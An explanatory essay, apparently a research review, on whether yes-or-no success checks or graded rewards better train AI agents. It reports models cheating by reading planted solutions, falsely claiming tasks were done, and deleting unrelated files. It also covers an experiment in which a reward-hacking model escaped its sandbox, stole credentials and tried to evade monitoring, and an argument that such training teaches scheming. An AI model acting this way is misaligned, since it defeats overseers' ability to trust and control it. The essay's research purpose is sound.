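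The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways. A freelance project can involve large files, images and software made for people, and a single mistake can spoil a long piece of work. A mathematics problem is mostly text, and models have a great deal of written mathematics to learn from. The benchmarks also measure what models can do, not which rewards they learned from. Both use yes-or-no success checks, since the Remote Labor Index counts how often people judge a result to be at least as good as a professional's. If the reward does explain part of the gap, the reason may be that programs can check millions of attempts more cheaply than people can.

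### What a fair comparison would need

To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of the same agent on the same tasks and change only the reward. Four versions would separate the effect of having two values from the effect of getting feedback rarely:

| | Once, at the end | At every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did the agent succeed? | Did it complete this stage? |
| Graded | How good was the result? | How much progress did it make? |

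The tasks should range from a few steps to several hundred. The researchers should vary the agent's starting success rate separately from task length, since longer tasks usually lower that rate and the two effects are easy to confuse. Some tasks should have answers a program can check, and others should need a person's judgement. People who don't know which reward trained each agent should score all the agents in the same way.

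Researchers would have to train the agents until they stopped improving. If training in the crystal study had stopped early, the sparse reward would have appeared to produce a worse agent, when it only produced one that learned more slowly. Researchers would also have to count the hours people spent on demonstrations, curricula, stage checks and reward weights, because a success signal that works only after weeks of demonstrations saves its designer little effort.

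If the agents with a single yes-or-no check always caught up eventually, the drawback of a success signal would be extra computing time, which designers could weigh against the risk of writing a bad reward. If they stopped improving on the longer tasks, as the video model did on FlowFree, while agents with yes-or-no checks at each stage kept improving, designers of complicated tasks would need more frequent feedback but not necessarily graded rewards.

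## Are success checks harder to exploit than designed rewards?

An agent that rarely succeeds at a task can still earn a success signal if the check accepts one of its failed attempts. Designed rewards have loopholes too, so the choice between designed rewards and success checks depends partly on which one agents exploit more.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise expected return under the proxy but lower it under the true objective. If no such change exists, improving the proxy score in training can never lower the expected return under the true objective.

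They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The clean rooms are worth 1, 1 and 3 to the owner, and the robot picks which ones to clean. A designer who doesn't know the owner's values might give the robot 1 point per clean room. This proxy is hackable because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.

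A success signal that gives 1 only for cleaning all three rooms is not hackable here, because cleaning all three is also the best choice for the owner, however much she values each room.

This advantage disappears when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one robot always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth 4 to the owner but scores 0 on the success signal. Another cleans all three rooms on 40% of days and does nothing on the rest, which is worth 2 on average but scores 0.4. Training on the success signal therefore favours the second robot.

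Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this nearly always happens if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. The simplest version of the argument mixes the best policy (clean everything) with the worst (clean nothing). Under the owner's values, always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is as good as a mixture that is 80% best policy. Under the success signal, it is only as good as a mixture that is 0% best policy. Any mixture in between, such as 40%, is worse for the owner than cleaning those two rooms but scores higher. This can be avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means that the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if the reward is the same for every policy, in which case the agent learns nothing from it.

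The theorem doesn't depend on how many values a reward can take, so it covers success signals. It also holds when considering only policies that already score close to the maximum. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, as in the example without chance, there are always proxies that are neither hackable nor trivial.

A success signal therefore passes this test only when the probability of success is all that matters, as it might be for a chess player who cares only about winning. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if people's broader values are the true objective. They also say their definition is arguably too strict. A reward counts as hackable if it could lead an agent astray, even if training never finds the harmful change. The theorem rules out a guarantee for both kinds of reward, but it doesn't show which kind agents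 exploit more in practice.

### Flawed scoring rules and flawed checks

Sometimes the environment works as intended but the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in the game *CoastRunners* kept circling to hit the same targets. A single reward for finishing the race would have given it no reason to circle.

In other cases, the designer rewards the right result, but the agent causes the check to record a result that never happened, or breaks a constraint that everyone took for granted. A success signal doesn't prevent either failure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. They include an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which let it fake success, and algorithms that bypassed human oversight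 when handling physical objects.

The same collection includes AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked so odd that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. One of the best arguments for success signals is that they leave agents free to find methods nobody thought of, but some of those methods are loopholes.

Even a check that never makes a mistake can be exploitable. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program does. A tool called a verifier then proves that the program meets the specification. The proof is sound, but a specification that requires nothing also passes, because every program meets it. A weak specification can pass too. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the model might require only that the answer be at least as large as every number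 in the list, which would allow an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

The researchers gave empty specifications a reward of zero. They also collected wrong outputs for each program and based half of the maximum reward on the share of these outputs that the specification ruled out. For comparison, they trained other models with a yes-or-no reward in place of this graded part. A model received the yes-or-no reward if its specification was provably at least as strong as a reference specification.

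The largest model's specifications ruled out 18.2% of wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 24.3% after training with the graded part and 17.6% after training with the yes-or-no part. For one program, the reference specification ruled out only two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained on the yes-or-no reward ruled out five, which was enough for full marks, so ruling out more would not have raised its reward. The model trained on the graded reward ruled out all eight.

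But the graded part was also exploitable. When the researchers removed the reward for passing the verifier, a smaller model wrote specifications that ruled out many more wrong outputs, but fewer of those specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. Grading only the specifications that passed gave the best results.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxy rewards on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. For five of the nine proxies, optimising the proxy better lowered the true reward, and for four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network was large enough.

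In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars also raised the average journey time.

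Of the nine proxies, four had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower true reward as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment, and four of them did harm. Success signals remove the weights, but the designer still has to decide what to measure, and most of the harmful mistakes were of that kind. Nine proxies is a small sample, however, and one of the wrongly weighted proxies did harm when agents trained on it for longer. All nine gave graded rewards, so the study doesn't show how success signals would have compared.

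More recent evidence suggests that ability can also reduce exploitation. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), language models could earn reward for a claim that the checker could not verify, whether or not it was true. The honest route required a certificate that the checker could verify. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less.

This fits how success signals work. An exploit can score at most 1, the same as an honest success, so an agent that nearly always succeeds has little to gain from cheating. The boat had much more to gain because it could keep collecting targets. But if an agent can't do a task at all, its honest attempts score 0, and cheating is the only way to get any reward. Partial credit would give it some reward for honest work.

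A success check also becomes less reliable as the task gets harder, even if the check doesn't change. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, about 8% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it gets a harder question right 0.1% of the time, about 91% of its accepted answers are wrong, and training mostly reinforces mistakes.

How much this matters depends on which wrong answers the check accepts. The model can learn to produce more of them if they have something in common, but not if they are random. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites studies suggesting that random errors may be tolerable, while systematic ones affect training in ways that the error rate doesn't predict. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from a check rose while its answers became less accurate, until the researchers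 added a correction based on audits.

Graded rewards can go wrong in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model judged answers against a list of weighted criteria. During training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

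### Models that can see the answers

It is hard to measure how often models cheat, because someone has to recognise the cheating. To solve this, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder with the solution and the tests to 89 pass-or-fail computing tasks, where the model could find it. Software recorded every time a model opened those files. The table shows how often this happened with different instructions.

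| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column of figures is probably the most realistic, because a designer can tell a model not to cheat but can't name loopholes she doesn't know about. Naming the loophole worked much better for every model, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction not to read the files might still allow it to run them.

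Not every run in the first column involved deception. In one, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had found and read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. However, the software recorded only use of the planted loophole, so it would have missed any other cheating.

The models cheated more on harder tasks, as one would expect if cheating offers the largest gain when honest success is unlikely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had found the same pattern in text-based games by deliberately making the tasks harder. It tested twelve models, whose average rate of cheating ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of games without cheating and had one of the lowest rates of cheating, so more skilled models don't always cheat more. In a series of word-guessing games, a model that had cheated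 once almost always cheated again.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Four of the models in the table cheated on between 78% and 100% of tasks that could be passed only by cheating. On another benchmark, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. Both of Roth's studies were of finished models rather than models in training, and neither compared success signals with graded rewards.

### What training on exploitable tasks can teach

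Companies that train language models now buy large numbers of tasks with automatic graders. For an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One said, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

Making a success check hard to exploit takes many rounds of testing and repair. In a bug-fixing task, for instance, the model might look up a published solution or find the repaired version in the project's later history. The interviews also revealed a milder problem, that many programs can pass the tests even though some are better designed than others. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained a top concern.

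In an experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if developers don't fix such tasks. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat on them, and its misbehaviour then spread well beyond them. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

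The model behaved well when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current episode. That makes it less alarming than an agent with its own long-term plans, but normal behavioural tests showed little evidence of a problem.

The experiment compares a model before and after it learned to cheat, so it provides little evidence about whether graded rewards would have been safer. It does show that a model that exploits a loophole in one coding task can learn to look for loopholes elsewhere, which makes a bad success check more harmful. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

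### Dishonesty that nobody detects

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that the problem extends beyond individual loopholes. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Success signals, designed rewards and reward models are all behaviorist in this sense. Such a reward can punish only lies that someone detects, so in effect it punishes getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to follow the rules unless it can get away with breaking them.

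Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks when it works honestly, and could cheat unnoticed on one task in ten. If it is always honest, its average reward is 0.5. If it cheats only when nobody would notice, its average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. A harsher punishment for cheating changes neither average, because this agent never gets caught.

Developers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to cheat and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner who is caught several times trying to escape. The prisoner still wants to leave and only learns more about which attempts will fail. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that gets most of its abilities from reinforcement learning. He fears that it would pretend to cooperate while waiting for a chance to seize power.

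One of several objections readers raised below the essay was that the overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and that they could use other AI systems to help. In the example, the overseers would have to make the undetectable tasks so rare, or so hard to recognise, that the agent never learns the pattern during training. This seems to be the best reply, although it would be hard for overseers to do in a complicated environment.

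The same reader pointed out that rewards cover a limited period, so training favours a grab for power only if it increases the reward within that period. Byrnes answers that people make plans far longer than anything they have experienced, citing his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Another reader expects the period to lengthen anyway, because many valuable tasks take months or years.

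Byrnes hopes that rewards could depend partly on what an AI is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, also from 2025, he suggests that human social instincts work like this, since people can feel proud just by imagining what their friends would think of them. A third objection, which Byrnes partly accepts, is that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well.

The Anthropic experiment supports part of his argument. Rewarding a model for cheating led it to do much worse things for a high score, but the researchers found no plans that extended beyond the episode.

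### Fewer parts to get wrong

The case for success checks is that they have fewer parts. A success signal given once at the end can be exploited only if it fails to measure the right thing, whereas a designed reward can also have bad weights or a term that the agent can collect repeatedly. The humanoid robots that scored well with unnatural gaits exploited graded terms for posture, speed and effort.

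A success check is also easier to audit, because a reviewer only has to decide whether each attempt that scored 1 really succeeded. With a graded reward, she would have to decide whether an attempt deserved 0.7 or 0.6. If she examines 300 random attempts that scored 1 and finds no false successes, she can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 1% of all such attempts. But her result applies only to the model she audited, and further training could lead the model to exploit a loophole that was too rare to appear in her sample. Exploits of a success check are also harder to notice, because they score 1 like any real success, whereas an implausibly high graded score might make her suspicious.

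A success check can also have more parts than its single-number signal suggests. It may include hundreds of tests, a simulated website and rules about which files the agent can open. Environment builders spend a lot of time repairing these parts. A graded reward that uses the same environment has the same exploitable flaws, plus any in its scoring rule.

Success checks are probably harder to exploit than designed rewards when the check is simple and the agent can often succeed honestly. Both conditions are less likely to hold in complicated environments. The agent has more ways to pass the check without succeeding, and honest success is rarer, so cheating becomes relatively more rewarding. The advantage is therefore least certain in the environments where people most want to use success checks instead of writing rewards.

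*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes closest to a direct test. It compares exact rewards with seven faulty versions of them, each with an error at one stage. One version checks only outcomes, for example, and another leaves the decision to a language model. The rewards based only on outcomes reached their maximum within a few steps, and the model learned nothing more from them. However, the study doesn't compare the faulty checks with graded rewards that people wrote.

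A fuller experiment would give teams of designers the same number of hours to write and repair either a success check, a graded reward, or a check that grades only the attempts that pass. Copies of one model would train on each, in environments with identical planted loopholes, and independent judges would measure how well the copies did what the designers wanted. Researchers would then repeat this with larger models and harder tasks. If success checks are harder to exploit, models trained on them should use fewer loopholes while doing the job equally well, even on tasks they can rarely complete honestly.

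## What does a success signal leave out?

Even a success check that no agent can exploit measures only whether the agent did the task. A robot that cleans the kitchen scores 1 even if it breaks a vase while cleaning. A success signal also leaves out how bad a failure was, how sure the agent was of its answer, and how well it did the task. Designers can account for each of these omissions, but some of the fixes require the same trade-offs that success signals were supposed to avoid.

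### Success at the expense of everything else

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose reward covers only some of the things its owner values. The owner always wants more of each thing, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot increases its reward as far as it can.

For example, a robot has 10 litres of water to divide between vegetables and flowers. If the vegetables get x litres and the flowers get y, the garden's value to its owner is

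ln x + ln y

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra litre worth less than the one before. The best split is 5 litres each, worth 3.22. Suppose the vegetables start with 2 litres and the flowers with 8, worth 2.77, and the reward counts only the vegetables' water. The robot's changes help the owner until the vegetables have 5 litres. Further changes do harm, and at 9.9 litres the garden is worth −0.01. The loss grows without limit as the flowers' share approaches zero.

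Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes converge on a final state, everything the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible level. How bad this is depends on how low that level is. If a separate hose guaranteed the flowers 2 litres, the robot would stop at 8 and 2, which is no worse than the start. In the researchers' example, the designer of a content recommendation website cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the reward includes only two of these, no matter which two, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

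Suppose instead that the robot has a pass mark, scoring 1 if the vegetables get at least 6 litres and 0 otherwise. Giving them exactly 6 is worth 3.18, close to the best possible value, and the robot earns nothing extra by giving them more. But a robot that gives them all 10 litres and kills the flowers also scores 1.

The theorems assume a reward that rises with every improvement in the things it covers, so they don't apply to this pass mark. They do apply when the robot can't be sure of passing. Suppose a sensor measures the vegetables' water with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 litre.

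| Litres for vegetables | Chance of passing | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 3.18 |
| 7 | 84% | 3.04 |
| 8 | 98% | 2.77 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 99.995% | −0.01 |

More water always improves the chance of passing, so a robot that maximises its success rate gives the flowers none. But its incentive to do so is much weaker than with a graded reward. Going from 9 litres to 9.9 turns a failure into a success only about once in 770 attempts, which might be too rare to affect training. With a reward of one point per litre, the last litre would add as much to the reward as the first.

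Something similar may happen with AI agents that write and run software. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), an analysis of reported failures, counts 48 incidents in which an agent cost its user money, mostly by setting up more computing resources than the job needed. Spare capacity makes a program less likely to fail, and a check on whether the program runs would not measure what that capacity costs.

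*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. According to the paper, success can make such damage harder to notice, because a user who sees that the job is done has less reason to look for it.

### Limits on what else the agent may change

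In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the problem disappears if the robot leaves everything its reward omits unchanged. Suppose the vegetables start with 2 litres of water, the flowers with 4, and another 4 litres are unused. A robot that can't touch the flowers' water gives the unused litres to the vegetables, and the garden's value rises from 2.08 to 3.18. The researchers accept that it is hard to keep a real robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

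The owner could also keep changing the reward to cover whatever matters most to her at the time. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for her to react. If it might waste resources, the safest choice, judged by the worst case, is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, at least in the model.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a penalty that doesn't require a list of things to protect. The agent loses reward when it makes situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. For example, it loses reward for breaking a vase because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole.

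The designer has to choose what "otherwise" means. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, including by eating their dinner. If it compares the present with what would have happened had it never acted, it can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work, such as by breaking a vase it has just saved from falling off a conveyor belt. The paper's solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

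The penalty still needs a weight. If the weight is too small, the agent breaks the vase to save time, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. People also want some irreversible changes, such as cracking eggs for an omelette.

In software, designers can list what the agent is allowed to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 tasks and counts any change the user didn't authorise as damage. Each task must therefore specify which items the agent may edit, which parts of them may change and whether it may notify anyone. An agent that sends an email without knowing which address the user meant can pass an ordinary check for task completion but fail this stricter test.

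A list of permitted changes is usually much shorter than a list of possible harms, and it needs no weights. The success check can require that the agent did the task and changed nothing else. This works well for databases and calendars, where software can record every change, but it would be much harder in a kitchen, where cleaning moves almost everything.

### Harmless and disastrous failures

Under a success signal, the self-driving car should drive whenever it has any chance of arriving. Likewise, a coding agent with a 1% chance of repairing a database and a 99% chance of wiping it should try the repair rather than stop to ask for help.

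Nearly 60% of the incidents in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* caused high or critical damage, as did 68% of the failures in setting up or configuring software. In one case, an agent added a software library without checking that it would work, crashed the whole program and reported that it had finished. These percentages probably overstate how often failures are serious, since people are more likely to report a lost database than a spelling mistake. They also don't show that success signals caused the failures.

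The simplest remedy is a third value. Suppose success scores 1, a harmless refusal scores 0 and a disaster scores −c. If every attempt ends in either success or disaster, and success has probability p, trying is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 99, the agent should try only if it is more than 99% likely to succeed. The designer still has to choose c, but she can do so by deciding how sure the agent should be before it acts, which is probably easier than saying how many repaired databases would make up for a lost one. The experiments on constructed preferences suggest that she might answer the two questions differently.

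She could also set a limit, such as at most one wiped database in 10,000 attempts, and have the training program adjust the penalty until the agent stays within it. If she instead used a success signal that scored every rule-breaking attempt as 0, a broken rule would count the same as any other failure, so training would not discourage the agent from breaking rules on tasks it was likely to fail anyway.

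### Rewards for guessing

A model can also refuse a question harmlessly, by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues proved that declining to answer is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Giving full credit for "I don't know" would not work either, because a model could then get a perfect score without answering anything.

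They argue that grading helps to explain why models keep bluffing after further training, though they also show that learning to predict text produces some errors by itself. They propose telling the model how confident it should be to give an answer. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the penalty c from the database example. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

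Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between users and applications. Even an arbitrary confidence threshold for answering is fair if the question includes it, and one model can do well at every threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid choosing a threshold. Their model gives an answer and its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and receives

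reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.20 if it claims to be certain and 0.27 if it states 30%. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

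Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were scored only on its confidence, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Under some other ways of scoring confidence, this strategy can still beat an honest attempt, even when correct answers earn a point. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, lower than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

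Damani and colleagues trained some copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and others on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 |
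| Factual questions, success signal | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Factual questions, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, success signal | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy. The model trained on factual questions with a success signal was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always claimed certainty. On six other sets of questions, training with the success signal raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the reward for honest confidence lowered it to 0.21. That is still a large error, and the model trained to report honest confidence sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

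This repair doesn't require anyone to state a trade-off. Accuracy and honesty don't conflict here, so the designer could multiply the squared error by any number between 0 and 1 and the best behaviour would stay the same. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on an answer, but the person who will live with the consequences can decide that after seeing the answer.

### Better and worse successes

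A signal that records only whether a trip arrived on time gives the same score to a smooth trip and one with a lot of hard braking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of ways to grade language models, makes a similar point about mathematics. A reward for the final answer doesn't measure the reasoning, so a model can earn it by reaching the right answer through faulty steps.

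Raising the pass mark makes success rarer and still ignores any differences above the mark. Many developers instead use a rubric, which breaks quality down into a list of yes-or-no questions. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes a separate rubric for each question, and another model judges whether an answer satisfies each item. The reward is

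total weight of the satisfied items / total weight of all items

A success signal is a rubric with one item. A longer rubric keeps the yes-or-no judgements and adds differences of degree.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours is essential, explaining why this is only a partial correction is important, and interpreting one of the test results is optional. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

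Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which a judge gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score, instead of using a weighted sum of the criteria. They found that fixed weights give developers more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

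In a smaller test, models trained on only the essential items scored 34.9% on HealthBench, and those trained on the full rubric scored 37.2%. Models trained on the full rubric without the labels marking some items as more important than others scored 38.8%. The extra items therefore seem to have helped, but labelling their importance did not.

### What a weighted sum gives up

With these weights, four optional items are worth 1.2 and an essential one is worth 1.0. If a parent asks about a baby with a fever, an answer that adds four minor tips but leaves out when to go to hospital would score higher than one that does the opposite. Anyone who sets these weights has accepted a trade-off that hardly anyone would endorse.

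*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models learn to make such exchanges. The paper trained a small model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is how well the answers satisfied detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is how well they met separate criteria, written by doctors, for whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. A language model scored both.

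| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All groups merged into one | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the advice to seek care in a long answer. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

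The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping the items helped because an easy item no longer earned credit by itself. If a group covers whether a patient needs urgent care, the model gets credit only when it satisfies every item in it. But the best version recovered less than half of the loss. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model could gain by writing more. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general conversation, but rose by 16 in creative writing.

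*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the same reversal but explains it differently. Judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of the questions, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's for 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or tedious.

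Both explanations are probably partly right. Changing only how the items were combined made a clear difference, so missing items can't fully explain the drop. But the model remained well below where it started even when the items were combined better, so the weighted sum can't fully explain it either.

Giving every item equal weight doesn't avoid the problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some items than on others. If satisfying one item raises the judge's score by 0.8 and satisfying another raises it by 0.2, the first counts four times as much, although nobody intended it to.

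### Vetoes and plain conjunctions

Several groups have responded by letting a failure on certain items cancel the whole score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails any essential item scores 0, however well it does on the others. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images accurately, cancels the credit for an answer if the judge confirms one of the listed errors.

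With a veto, no number of minor tips can make up for the missing advice in the case of the feverish baby. The designer still has to choose weights for every item without a veto. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) divides its items into requirements, bonuses and penalties, and needs two extra numbers to set how much the bonuses and penalties count. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, has non-negotiable rules, but its designers chose its other weights by experiment to balance safety against usefulness.

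Vetoes also allow trade-offs when the agent isn't sure what will happen. Suppose a cautious plan always earns 0.6, while a bolder plan has a 75% chance of earning 0.9 and a 25% chance of breaking a rule and scoring 0. The bolder plan has the higher expected reward, 0.675, so the agent should choose it, even if the designer considers the rule absolute.

A plain conjunction gives 1 if every item holds and 0 otherwise, so it has no weights. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tested it on requests with many explicit instructions, such as to recommend five to eight hikes, list them in order of length and give each time in a set format. A model trained on the conjunction followed every instruction in 58.1% of test cases, up from 51.4% before training. A model rewarded for the share of instructions it followed reached 53.6%. The test counted only perfect answers, which favours the conjunction. Even so, the reward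 for partial success did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4% to 56.4%.

A conjunction doesn't need weights when the agent can satisfy every item, because it never has to choose between them. If the user can have both the order of hikes and the time format she wants, it doesn't matter which she cares about more. The items also have to cover everything that matters, and they have to be plain facts, because a limit such as "within 30 minutes" contains its own trade-off.

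A conjunction is harder to learn from when its list is long, just as success is rarer when it depends on a long run of choices. A longer list also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge is right about each of 20 items 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a perfect answer only 36% of the time. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its groups into one, every attempt got the same score in about two thirds of the batches, so the model learned nothing from those batches.

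More complicated environments also bring more conflicts between items. A robot may be unable to finish tidying during the baby's nap without waking the baby. Someone then has to decide whether a quiet, half-tidy house is better than a tidy one with a crying baby, but a signal that requires both a tidy house and a sleeping baby gives either outcome a 0.
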